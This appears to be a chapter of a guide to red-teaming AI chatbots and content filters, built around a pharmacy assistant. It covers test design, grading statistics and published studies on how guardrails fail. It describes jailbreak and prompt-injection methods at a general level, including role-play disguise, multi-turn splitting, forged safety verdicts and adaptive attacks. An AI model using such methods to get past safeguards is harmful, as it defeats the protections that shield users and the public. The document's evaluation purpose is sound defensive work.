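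A similar dispute followed a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) that 14% of the chatbots' answers about voting logistics in October were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it had found similar results on the web.

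Testing the website is the right check, since Anthropic's explanation implies fewer errors there. The comparison is more conclusive if the nonprofit asked the same questions through the API and on the website at about the same time. Even if the totals match, the errors may differ. A chatbot might get 33 of 100 questions wrong through the API and 33 wrong on the website, with only 15 in common. The totals would then be a fair guide to how often it misinforms voters, but a developer who fixed the API errors would miss 18 of those on the website.

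The dates matter too, because answers from early and late October could come from different set-ups. In mid-October, Anthropic said in *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) that it had continued to strengthen its election safeguards, which include directing people to accurate voting information. Microsoft has also said that it improved Copilot's election answers.

Publishing a test's materials lets other people rerun it after such changes. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), another election test, covers 2,400 responses, 400 from each model. Its appendices contain the English and Spanish prompts and the instructions for coding replies to the adversarial prompts.

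The pharmacy's tester should run the main battery through the pharmacy's website and keep the API for finding out why an item failed.

### Account, version and conversation state

Two people can get different answers from the same chatbot on the same day, so the tester should record the country, the stated age, whether the account is free or paid, and any saved memory or personal settings. In *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, Hsu describes research into such differences by Adam Berinsky and two colleagues, who thought it was too early for firm conclusions about bias or accuracy.

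Running the battery can also raise the account's perceived risk. OpenAI adjusts some refusals to that risk, so after a few hundred hostile items, those near the end of the run could face stricter guardrails than those near the start. Shuffling the order prevents this from affecting one category more than another. The tester can also send the same few items at the beginning, middle and end, and compare the outcomes.

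Those repeated items also help with version control. Through an API, the tester can usually request a dated version of a model. Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026), for example, report using the GPT-4o-mini release of 18 July 2024 in *Large Empirical Case Study*. Consumer products often show only a general name, so the tester has to rely on the date and time of each reply. Even with a dated model, the developer can update a filter in front of it without changing the model's name. The pharmacy should keep a copy of its system prompt with every run, since an edit to the delivery instructions might affect how the assistant handles opioids.

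Each single-prompt item should start in a new conversation with memory turned off. Otherwise a refusal on item 12 may make the model more cautious on item 13. Scripted conversations are harder to run because the assistant's replies vary, so the customer's next line may no longer make sense. Through an API, the tester can supply the assistant's earlier replies along with the customer's lines. Every run then has the same history, but that history may include replies the model would never have given.

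Sampling settings, of which temperature is the best known, control how much randomness enters the model's choice of words. At a low temperature the model mostly picks its most likely next words, and at a higher one it picks less likely words more often. Bhatt and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7. A temperature of zero makes replies more repeatable, though not always identical, but it is a poor choice if the pharmacy's customers get replies at 0.7.

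### Working out which layer acted

From outside, the tester sees only the reply and has to infer which guardrail produced it. The usual signs are helpful but ambiguous:

| What the tester sees | Likely layer | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| An error code and no text | Input filter | A usage limit, a faulty request or a restriction on the account |
| The same fixed message for many different items | Input or output filter | A system prompt that dictates the wording, or a stock phrase from training |
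| A reply that stops partway or disappears | Output filter | A length limit, a lost connection or a software fault |
| A refusal that discusses the request in the model's own words | Trained refusal | The system prompt, an instruction added by a filter, or a different model |
| A locked account | Account monitoring | Too many messages in a short time, or a payment problem |

Refusals in the model's own words are the easiest to misread. If an input filter has added a warning to the prompt, the tester may wrongly attribute the resulting refusal to the model's training. In Bhatt and colleagues' experiments with agents, a filter that searched for suspicious phrases returned an error to the agent, which could then try something else. A tester who read only the agent's last message might never learn that the filter had acted.

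Some follow-up tests can narrow down the cause. If a reply stops partway, the tester can request a harmless reply of the same length. If that one finishes, a length limit is unlikely. If an error appears, the tester can send a harmless message from the same account to check whether the account still works. Timing is weaker evidence. A block that arrives before the model could have written anything points to an input filter, but a slow block could come from either an output filter or an input filter with a slow reasoning step.

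The best evidence of which layer acted comes from switching off one layer and sending the item again. The pharmacy can do this with its own filter and system prompt, but not with the developer's safeguards. If the layer is still unclear, the tester should record it as unknown, because a wrong guess could lead the pharmacy to replace a working filter. The record should also include the complete reply, any status code and the times at which the text began and ended.

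### The GAO audit

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending and programmes for the US Congress, tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini in spring 2026. As described in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), investigators chose two scenarios, a mass-casualty attack and an attack on the electrical grid, and randomly assigned the four platforms to them. Every platform produced a feasible plan in less than 12 hours. Each also refused requests, removed information or suspended the account at some point, but investigators got past these safeguards with common techniques.

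This was adaptive red teaming, since the investigators improvised. They went through each platform only once, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), and GAO withheld the prompts for safety reasons. The audit is strong evidence that people could get past all four platforms' guardrails that spring, especially because GAO had experts check the plans instead of having a program grade them. But we can't use it to estimate a failure rate for any platform. We also can't use it to rank the platforms, because they faced different scenarios and GAO concealed which platform produced each result. Anthropic disputed the comparison between the models, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

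FedScoop also describes how one company classified the replies to more than 300 of GAO's prompts. About a third were benign answers, a third were refusals and a third steered the investigators towards something less harmful. Kevin Walsh of GAO said this was almost "showing off their safeguards", but the investigators still got the information they wanted. Both accounts can be true. The thirds are approximate, so there could have been a few disallowed replies, and answers that look benign separately may add up to a plan. The guardrails did well if each prompt is scored separately, but failed if the whole attempt is scored. A battery's instructions should therefore state which of the two to score. For a scripted conversation, the pharmacy might count the whole item as a failure if the customer can assemble a disallowed answer from the replies.

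The order of events also matters. Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026) reports that one platform locked GAO's account only after providing the information. Another erased parts of a conversation, possibly by mistake. GAO's summary table puts refusals, removals and suspensions into a single yes-or-no row, which hides these differences. The suspension might help prevent a second attack, but graders should still count the first as a success for the attacker.

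The companies objected that the audit had no control group to show whether a search engine would have produced the same material. GAO acknowledged that the information wasn't new, but said the platforms had turned it into viable plans in hours rather than weeks or months. To measure the time saved, GAO would have needed similar investigators using only a search engine. The objection weakens the claim about speed but not the evidence that the guardrails failed. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, also pointed out that GAO used a paid US account, to which different moderation rules apply. The result may therefore not hold for free accounts.

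According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN tested ten chatbots across 18 scenarios in November and December 2025, using accounts posing as 13-year-old boys. Eight of the ten would help plan violent attacks. This test provides a better basis for comparing products than GAO's because its account type, period and set of scenarios are stated, although an adult's account might get different replies.

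### Repeating each item

A single run can mislead because the same prompt can get a refusal on one run and an answer on the next. If an item gets a disallowed reply 20% of the time, one run has an 80% chance of missing the problem. Ten independent runs have about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>) of producing at least one failure.

Suppose the pharmacy is choosing between two assistants and tries 100 hostile items on each. The first always fails the same 10 items and never fails the others. The second has a one-in-ten chance of failing each item on any run. In a single run, each would fail about 10 items. Over five runs, the first would still have failed only those 10, while the second would have failed about 41 different items at least once, because 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.41. An engineer can look for the first assistant's few specific weaknesses, but almost anyone who keeps trying can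 get the second to fail.

One run can also make a useless repair look successful. If the pharmacy adjusts the second assistant and retests only the 10 items that failed, about 9 will pass even if the adjustment did nothing. The tester should run all 100 items several times before and after the change, then report the average failure rate and the share of items that failed at least once. The report should also give the number of runs, because that share rises as runs are added. Repeating items does not replace testing more of them, since five replies to one prompt are weak evidence about how the assistant handles other prompts.

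The variation can be larger than the effect a tester hopes to measure. Bhatt and colleagues compared two versions of an automated search for attacks on an agent that could read email and change files. They ran each version with five random seeds, the numbers that start a program's random choices. Each run found between 0 and 16 possible attacks. One version averaged 4.6 and the other 1.8, but neither was consistently better across the seeds. The higher average came largely from one run with 16 findings, and someone who had tried only that seed would have greatly overestimated that version. Much of the variation came from the search, which explored different routes each time, so a fixed battery should vary less. Still, States United's *AI and Elections* found that ChatGPT and Google AI responded inconsistently even to common voter questions.

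### Human and model graders

After the run, a grader must decide whether each reply was disallowed. Searching for phrases such as "I can't help" is unreliable, because a reply may apologise and then name a supplier of opioids, or agree to help and then give the customer nothing usable. The pharmacy's written criteria should settle such cases in advance, with examples. They might state that a reply fails if it gives a customer a practical way to get a prescription drug without a prescription, whatever else it contains.

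Pass-or-fail grading also gives a vague hint and a dangerous dose the same score. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those included a principled reason for their scale. The pharmacy could define its levels by consequences, such as whether a pharmacist would need to contact the customer.

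Two people should grade a sample independently, to test the criteria as well as the graders. Raw agreement can be flattering when most replies are acceptable. Suppose two pharmacists agree on 92% of replies and each marks 10% as disallowed. If they had marked replies at random at those rates, they would still have agreed on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, compares the improvement over chance with the largest possible improvement:

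(0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.56.

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With a value of 0.56, the pharmacists should read the disputed replies together and rewrite the criteria before grading the rest.

Large batteries produce too many replies for people to read, so testers often have a language model grade them against the criteria. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras et al., 2025) tested commonly used model graders and found that changes such as a different reply style could raise the share of harmful replies they missed by up to 24 percentage points. Some graders passed every harmful reply when the replies were altered to deceive them. A chatty assistant and a terse one could therefore get different scores for equally harmful content.

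Automatic graders can also produce too many false positives. In Bhatt and colleagues' experiments, between 70% and 90% of the automatic findings were false. Their detector used fixed rules rather than a language model, and often flagged coincidental patterns. They counted an attack as verified only if a malicious instruction led directly to a dangerous action that succeeded. One version of the search produced 18 findings and no verified attacks.

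### Correcting for the grader's errors

The pharmacy can measure its grader's mistakes and adjust the result for them. A grader's sensitivity is the share of disallowed replies it marks as disallowed, and its specificity is the share of acceptable replies it marks as acceptable. Suppose pharmacists read 400 replies and find 100 disallowed and 300 acceptable. If the grader marked 90 of the 100 as disallowed and 285 of the 300 as acceptable, its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is 95%.

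The observed rate includes the disallowed replies that the grader catches and the acceptable ones that it wrongly flags:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If the grader marks 12% of the battery's replies as disallowed, the corrected rate is

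(0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.85 ≈ 8.2%.

Of 1,000 replies, about 82 would be disallowed, and the grader would catch 74 of them. It would also flag 46 of the 918 acceptable replies, for a total of 120 flags. More than a third of those flags would be false, even though the grader correctly passes 95% of acceptable replies, because acceptable replies far outnumber disallowed ones.

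The correction can change a comparison considerably. A second assistant with an observed failure rate of 6%, half that of the first, has a corrected rate of 0.01 / 0.85, or about 1.2%, which is roughly a seventh of the first assistant's 8.2%.

When failures are rare, the corrected rate depends heavily on specificity. With the same observed rate of 12%, it would be 10.3% if specificity were 97% and 4.9% if specificity were 92%. If the observed rate is below 5% and the assumed specificity is 95%, the formula gives a negative number. That could be chance, or the grader may raise fewer false alarms on this battery than it did on the pharmacists' sample.

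The sample should therefore come from the same battery and product, and include replies that the grader passed. Checking only the flagged replies shows how many flags are wrong but not how many failures the grader missed. Graders can react to style, so the pharmacists should also check a separate sample for each assistant. A single correction would work for both only if the grader made the same errors on each.

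### Comparing filters at the same false-alarm rate

Filters need a fair comparison too. Suppose two vendors offer the pharmacy a filter, each with its own default threshold. The tester runs 200 harmful items and 1,000 ordinary customer messages through both, then moves Filter A's threshold until it blocks as few ordinary messages as Filter B:

| | Detection rate at default | False-alarm rate at default | Detection rate at 1% false alarms |
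|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 90% | 8% | 62% |
| Filter B | 80% | 1% | 80% |

Filter A catches more at its default setting only because it blocks more of everything. At the same false-alarm rate, Filter B is clearly better. At their default settings, Filter A would wrongly block about 79,000 of the pharmacy's 989,000 ordinary messages a month, and Filter B would wrongly block about 9,900.

To match the filters, the tester sets each filter's threshold just below its tenth-highest score on the 1,000 ordinary messages, so that 10 messages are above it. The tester should then check the rate on a second set of ordinary messages, because a threshold fitted to one set may do slightly worse on another. Benign controls are unsuitable for this step, because a filter that blocks 1% of them would probably block far fewer ordinary messages. Some products return only "blocked" or "allowed", with no score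 or adjustable threshold. For those, the tester has to report both rates and may be unable to name a winner.

The choice of false-alarm rate can also change which filter scores better, since one may be better at 1% and the other at 5%. The pharmacy should base the rate on how many false alarms it can tolerate. Even a 1% rate would wrongly block almost 10,000 messages a month, compared with the 1,000 disallowed messages it receives, so it might insist on 0.1%. If the test included only 1,000 ordinary messages, the threshold for that rate would depend on a single message, so the tester would need many more.

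## Kinds of failure that batteries have found

A battery finds rare failures with little effort because the tester does not have to wait for a customer to cause one. If 40% of the pharmacy's 100 disguised requests a month get through, a random sample of 10,000 messages contains 0.4 misses on average, and about two in three such samples contain none. A battery of 100 disguised requests written for the test would show about 40 misses. To find 40 in traffic, the pharmacy would have to check every message from a month and recognise the disguised requests among them.

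Engineers can also sort forty misses to look for a pattern, which they can't do with a single miss from a traffic sample. Suppose half the battery's items hide the request in a story and half add a false claim to be a doctor. If 36 of the 40 misses come from the story items, the pharmacy has probably found a failure class, a group of wrong outcomes that share a cause, and its engineers know where to look first.

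### Four comparisons

Much of the evidence on failure classes comes from four studies that put several systems through the same tests. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, November 2025) tested ten publicly downloadable filter models on 1,445 prompts (1,300 already published and 145 new) in 21 categories. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) compared eight systems: JEV, a commercial product that answers preset questions about a message with probabilities; five general-purpose models instructed to act as judges; and two purpose-built filters, Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard 2. Its fifty attack variants covered four tasks, including moderating requests and detecting phishing emails.

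Security companies ran the other two. Palo Alto Networks, which sells products that protect AI systems, compared three hosted platforms in early 2025. Conley and Chang tested 15 proprietary models for Cisco in May 2026 (*Proprietary Problems*, 2026). SiliconANGLE reports in *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe from multi-turn* (2026) that the findings are meant to inform Cisco's AI Defense product. It also quotes the report's argument that security has to move outside the model, which is where AI Defense works.

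A company's commercial interest is a reason to check how it chose its prompts, though it doesn't make the counts wrong. Palo Alto Networks used jailbreaks that had already worked elsewhere, and Cisco deliberately included prompts with high success rates, which in both cases pushes the failure rates up.

### Reliance on surface wording

Young's published prompts are mostly open requests for harmful things, while many of the new ones put the request in a business or research setting. Qwen3Guard-8B, a filter from Alibaba, had the best overall accuracy, at 85.3%, but it handled 91.0% of the published prompts correctly and only 33.8% of the new ones. Across all ten filters, 87.3% of the harmful requests in corporate language got through. Young concludes that filters depend heavily on matching patterns in the text and identify its purpose poorly.

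The two sets also differ in their mix, which accounts for some of the gaps. About 500 of the 1,300 published prompts are harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones, so a filter that passes nearly everything does much better on the published set. Llama Guard 3 8B fell from 51.1% to 24.8%. It passed 97.3% of harmless prompts overall, and if that rate held in both sets, its results on the harmful prompts were:

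- published: 0.511 × 1,300 ≈ 664 correct, minus 486 harmless ones, leaves 178 of 800, or 22%;
- new: 0.248 × 145 ≈ 36 correct, minus 10 harmless ones, leaves 26 of 135, or 19%.

Its detection rate barely changed, and the mix produced almost the whole gap. The same calculation for Qwen3Guard gives a fall from about 91% to about 30%, so the new prompts were harder for it to detect.

Palo Alto Networks also blames disguise for the misses. Role-play accounted for 42 of the 51 missed prompts it classified on Platform 1, 10 of 11 on Platform 2 and 7 of 9 on Platform 3. These figures are limited evidence, because if most of the 123 jailbreaks used role-play, most of the misses would too, even if the filters handled every style equally badly. The counts for Platform 1 are also incomplete, since 65 blocked and 51 missed prompts add up to 116, not 123.

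A comparison is cleaner when only one sentence changes. Li and colleagues added a statement to phishing emails that the message was a training example. Llama Guard 3 then missed 62% of the phishing it had caught before, while JEV missed none. Random variation can't explain the drop, because Llama Guard 3 gave identical answers when Li's team resent unchanged emails. A similar statement had the opposite effect on Prompt Guard 2 in a different task, raising the share of instructions it detected in the output of software tools from 66% to 100%. Li's team attributes this to Prompt Guard 2's training, because a filter trained to recognise planted instructions may treat any comment about the input as a sign of an attack.

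### Blindness to earlier turns

*AgentHazard* (2026), a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents that operate computers, breaks each task into steps that look harmless separately. It gave filters the first step, then the first two, and so on up to the whole task. Llama Guard 3 8B flagged 4.1% of tasks when given only the first step, 11.6% when given two and 27.0% when given all of them. Qwen3Guard-8B's rate rose from 0.9% to 16.2%. The tasks stayed the same, so the filters improved because they saw more steps. No later step was tested alone, however, so the last step might have been enough by itself for a filter to flag the task.

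Even a filter that receives the whole conversation can fail this way because of its instructions. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) prints the template it used for most of its filters, which contains an instruction to judge "ONLY THE LAST" user message. Removing such an instruction would help only if the filter can connect the turns. The best filter in *AgentHazard* missed 73% of the tasks even when it was shown every step. Filters differ a good deal in this ability. On human-written conversations in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), Qwen3Guard gave a randomly chosen harmful conversation a higher risk score than a harmless one 99.7% of the time. Llama Guard 3 did so 69.5% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

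Conley and Chang looked at the models' own refusals, without system prompts or content filters. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts and ran a total of 6,986 attacks that continued over several turns. Single prompts succeeded between 2.2% and 64.9% of the time, depending on the model, and multi-turn attacks between 7.9% and 88.3%. The ranking changed as well:

| Model | Success of single prompts | Success of multi-turn attacks |
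|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

Gemini 3 Pro looks almost twice as safe as Amazon's Nova 2 Lite when tested with single prompts, but in conversations, attacks on Gemini succeeded about nine times as often.

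The difference can't all be attributed to the number of turns, because the attacker in the conversations could also adapt to the model's replies, and the two tests used different sets of attacks. All three Nova models resisted attacks better in conversation, possibly because the single prompts relied more on tricks that work on them. The two Grok rows make a better comparison because only the reasoning setting changed. Turning on reasoning, which makes the model work through a request before answering, halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks.

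Even a real multi-turn effect may come from a single technique. *APort Vault* (2026) tested agents that can make payments. Attacks with forged receipts obtained a forbidden transfer in 1 of 2,184 single-turn attempts and 112 of 2,183 multi-turn ones. Plain requests to transfer money succeeded in 1 of 13,188 single-turn attempts and 3 of 12,730 multi-turn ones. Reporting only the rates for all techniques combined would suggest a general weakness in long conversations, when the agents' main problem was trusting receipts.

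### Weak languages

In early multilingual batteries, which put the same requests into several languages, models refused less reliably in languages with little training text, such as Swahili and Javanese. The usual explanation is the shortage of safety training outside English. However, *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) reran MultiJail, an older battery in ten languages, on 13 models from 2025 and 2026. The gap had largely closed for the most capable models and was close to zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

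This pattern has sometimes reversed, with models more vulnerable in English than in the languages with the least training text. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) used the same battery on 61 configurations and found this reversal in 22. These included all 16 Grok configurations, which had an average attack success rate of 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. The study counted each randomness setting as a separate configuration, so the 22 represent far fewer models. Failing to understand the Bengali requests could make Grok's replies look safe, but the team found signs of incomprehension in only 2.2% of its safe replies, too few to explain the difference. A shortage of safety training outside English can't explain it either, because that would make English the safest language.

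Incomplete translations can make guardrails look weaker in a language than they are. In Li and colleagues' first run, Chinese versions of harmful requests got past 8% of JEV's blocks and between 23% and 38% of the other judges' blocks, which made the general-purpose models look weaker in Chinese. But the translation model had silently refused 43% of the requests, so many items no longer contained the request they were meant to test. With complete translations, the rates for all six systems were between 8% and 14%, with no clear difference between them.

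Filters can also be too strict in another language. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a multilingual filter with training examples built to remove a shortcut in which non-Latin script alone raises the danger score. A filter with this shortcut could block a pharmacy customer who asks about delivery times in Arabic. To detect this, testers need translated benign controls as well as translated attacks.

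Many filters take a written policy as input along with the message. Pakzad (2026) reports in *From Evaluation to Guardrails* that some gave different scores when the same policy was in Farsi instead of English. Pakzad works on guardrails at Mozilla.ai, which offers software for running them.

### Over-blocking of harmless text

Li's team tested over-blocking with 100 harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones. JEV flagged 27% of them, and the five general-purpose judges flagged between 9% and 17%. JEV seems to have flagged more because it is stricter, since it was also the least likely to reverse a correct decision. When the team added a sentence asking only why someone might make the harmful request, GPT-6 Astra passed 56% of the requests it had flagged before, and JEV passed 9% of its own.

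A two-by-two experiment like the pharmacy's separated the effects of the parts of that sentence. For the general-purpose judges, the request for a general explanation produced the whole effect, and the stated teaching purpose had none. Li's team suggests that these judges assess the requested answer, while JEV assesses the harmful request inside the message. If so, the same property protects JEV against this attack and causes its false alarms. GPT-6 Astra's passes aren't all mistakes, because an explanation of motives may do little harm. The team did not record how an assistant would have replied.

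In Palo Alto Networks' test, the false alarms were mostly on code reviews and mathematics. Platform 1's input filter blocked one harmless prompt and Platform 2's blocked six, all of them code reviews. Platform 3's blocked 25 code reviews, and most of the other harmless prompts it blocked were mathematics. The company suspects that the filters misclassify features of ordinary code as an attack. Code and mathematics are both full of symbols, so Platform 3's filter might be reacting to the symbols rather than the subject. A tester could check this by writing the same sum once in symbols and once in words. The strict settings probably also contributed, and a second run at a looser setting would show how much.

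### Limits on inspected length

Some filters read only a limited amount of text, so a disallowed sentence far enough into a long message should escape them. There is less evidence for this kind of failure than for the others. Li and colleagues added 1,000 to 16,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) of padding to harmful requests, in three different positions. No system let through more than 5% of the requests it had flagged before the padding was added. The general-purpose judges changed 4.8% to 8.6% of their decisions when they saw the same moderation request again, so the padding had no detectable effect on them.

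This result doesn't rule out a length limit. JEV accepts up to 64,000 tokens, and the longest padding was a quarter of that, so the experiment tested only whether harmless text dilutes a harmful request. The team also planned to compare borderline requests with clear ones, but later found that its "borderline" group was further from the threshold than the clear group. To find a cut-off in its own filter, the pharmacy would have to send messages longer than the stated limit, placing the disallowed sentence before the limit in some and after it in others.

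Length can distort a battery's results in another way. If the harmful conversations in a set tend to be longer than the harmless ones, a filter can score well just by flagging long conversations. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* left one public set of conversations out of its main comparison because of a problem with their length.

### Disagreement between layers

Palo Alto Networks used the same model on all three platforms, so it could compare the layers directly. With the input filters off, the model refused 109 of the 123 jailbreaks and gave a harmful reply to the other 14. According to the company's breakdown, the output filters stopped 9 of those replies on Platform 1, 13 on Platform 2 and 8 on Platform 3. Its summary gives much lower counts (two, one and none). These may cover only prompts that had also got past the input filter, but the company doesn't reconcile the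 figures.

Guardrail layers give different results partly because an input filter judges a request before the model replies. Palo Alto Networks classified 51 missed prompts on Platform 1, and only five led to harmful content. A tester who looked only at the input filter would have reported about ten times as many failures as users could have exploited.

A layer can also fail when a prompt includes text that imitates another layer's output. Li and colleagues added fake results from an earlier safety check to phishing emails. With one such forgery, JEV let through 24% of the emails it had flagged before. Combining two forgeries raised this to 29%, compared with 33% for GPT-6 Astra and 8% to 11% for the three GLM judges. Text that only claimed authority, such as an administrator's approval, got no more than 5% past JEV, so the weakness seems to be in how these systems treat a stated verdict.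 The same forgeries never got past JEV on ordinary requests. Li's team thinks a forged verdict has more influence when no single rule settles the case, as with phishing.

Young found that two filters sometimes answered the prompt as a chatbot would instead of returning a verdict. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of its responses and IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%. Young suspects that both reverted to the general assistant training they had received before their safety training. In most products, users would never see what the filter wrote, so the danger depends on how the rest of the software handles a response with no verdict. Software that treats it as "safe" would let the message through.

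### From a pattern of failures to a cause

Testers who know how a guardrail works can predict its failures and check the predictions. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) did this for six published defences, using 100 jailbreaks and six open models. One defence flags text to which a language model assigns low probability, which works well against machine-generated gibberish. Fluent jailbreaks should get past it, and it caught none in 3,000 tests. Another defence deletes words from the end of a prompt, in case the attack is attached there, and checks what remains. If the harmful meaning runs through the whole prompt, deleting more words should make no difference, and the attack success rate was indeed the same at every deletion depth.

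The pharmacy can't see inside its vendor's filter, so its tester has to infer the filter's design from its failures, and several designs can produce the same failures. Suppose the filter blocks a disallowed request in one message but passes it when the customer spreads it over four turns. The filter may check only the latest message, or it may score every message and average the scores, so that harmless turns offset the harmful ones.

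These two designs respond differently to a conversation that opens with the complete disallowed request and continues with harmless remarks. If the model's own refusals are set aside, a filter that reads only the latest message would block the first message and pass the second. A filter that averages over the conversation might still block the second and pass messages only after several harmless ones. If blocking stops right after the first message, the tester can rule out simple averaging. A filter that reads the whole conversation but is instructed to judge only the latest message would produce the same result, so the tester should report that the filter acts as if it read only that message.

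Young's result for Qwen3Guard also has more than one explanation. Young suggests that the filter's training data may have included the published prompts, but acknowledges that the study can't prove this. The filter might never have seen them and just be better at detecting openly harmful wording. Some of the new prompts might also be wrongly labelled as harmful. One asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering (manipulating people into giving up information). A filter could reasonably pass it. The annotators agreed closely, but they may have shared an overly strict view of what to block.

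Testing new prompts as blunt as the published ones would help separate these explanations. If Qwen3Guard caught them, memorised prompts would be an unlikely cause, and wording or labels would be more likely. Young wrote ten direct requests for dangerous help, too few to tell which explanation is right.

### Missing classes and adaptive attackers

A battery can't find a failure class if none of its items could trigger it. If the pharmacy's customers can upload photographs of prescriptions but every item is typed, a perfect score doesn't measure how the system handles forged prescriptions. People who know the setting can fill some of these gaps. Pakzad's project had native speakers evaluate replies to scenarios about refugees and asylum seekers in five languages. Policies developed from this work were used to show that some filters approved claims they couldn't check, such as the existence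 of an aid organisation. A collection of jailbreaks would probably have missed this failure, because it can occur without an attack. Testers can also find further classes in logs of real attackers.

Saved replies occasionally reveal a kind of failure that nobody planned to test. Young's showed a filter answering like a chatbot, which none of the 21 categories was designed to make it do. Recording only "correct" or "incorrect" would have hidden this behaviour.

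Success against a fixed set overstates robustness because the attacks stay the same, while a real attacker can learn from each refusal and try something else. MetaSecAlign, a defence against instructions planted in material that an agent reads, let through 2% of the attacks in a standard fixed benchmark. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested it with an automated search that adapted to the defence, and 96% of the attacks succeeded. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested the same defence and two others that do well on fixed benchmarks, and its adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time. The gap between 96% and 50% illustrates that an adaptive result depends on the attacker's skill and persistence as well as the defence.

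Results from adaptive tests can also have more than one explanation. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that adaptive attacks worked far better than fixed disguises such as encoding or splitting a request. Fable 5 appeared more robust to one kind of adaptive search, but largely because it declined to engage. The pharmacy would need benign controls to find out whether a model that refuses so readily also turns away legitimate customers.

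Fixed attacks remain useful as a minimum test, because a product that fails them would be easy to exploit with methods already in circulation. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) includes only fixed attacks in this version of its proposed minimum standard. It observes that these attacks tend to stop producing new successes against the most robust models, while adaptive methods can still work. Adaptive methods take far more resources, because each one needs a fresh search against the live system.

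## What a count of failures can establish

A product can pass every item in a battery and still fail on similar prompts. If the pharmacy's assistant gives a disallowed reply to 1% of disguised requests, it has a 37% chance of passing all 100 in a battery. Even if the battery's prompts resembled customers' messages, which is a separate question, the tester would still have to estimate from the count how often the assistant fails on other prompts of the same kind.

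In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats a test's questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen set. For the pharmacy, that set would be all the disguised requests its writers could have produced by the same method. The tester wants to know the failure rate across the whole set.

### A clean result and the rule of three

If the failure rate is p and the outcomes are independent, each prompt passes with probability 1 − p, and all n prompts pass with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The tester knows n and wants to know p, so the usual approach is to find the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

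(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended that surgeons use the rule for samples of more than 30 patients when reading about operations with no reported complications.

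The pharmacy's 100 clean results put the failure rate below about 3%, with 95% confidence. With no failures in 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, the exact bound is 0.57%, or about one in 174. A higher rate is still possible, but it would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time.

The bound is the top of a plausible range, so it is a poor estimate of the failure rate. Suppose one vendor's filter passes 520 prompts without a failure and another's passes 2,100. The bounds are 0.57% and 0.14%, and a buyer who took them for failure rates would think the first filter fails four times as often, though the tests differ only in size. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such bounds out of caution can backfire when they are carried into later predictions or decisions.

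### How far a clean result should shift the odds

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares two possible failure rates, one half the other, and calculates how far a clean result should shift belief towards the lower one. The measure is the likelihood ratio: the chance of a clean result at the higher rate, divided by its chance at the lower rate. For 520 prompts and rates of 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is

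0.99<sup>520</sup> / 0.995<sup>520</sup> ≈ 0.0054 / 0.0738 ≈ 0.073.

Someone who began with even odds between the two rates should now favour the lower one by about 14 to 1. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, so even odds move only to 1.3 to 1. The shift is smaller because seeing no failures is unsurprising when failures are rare.

Kaur uses "false certification" for a clean result from a system with too high a failure rate. A system that fails on 0.1% of prompts has a 59.4% chance of passing all 520. The table gives the number of prompts, all of which must pass, for several standards of evidence:

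| Higher failure rate | Odds on it halve | Odds fall tenfold | Odds fall a hundredfold | False certification below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 | 299 |
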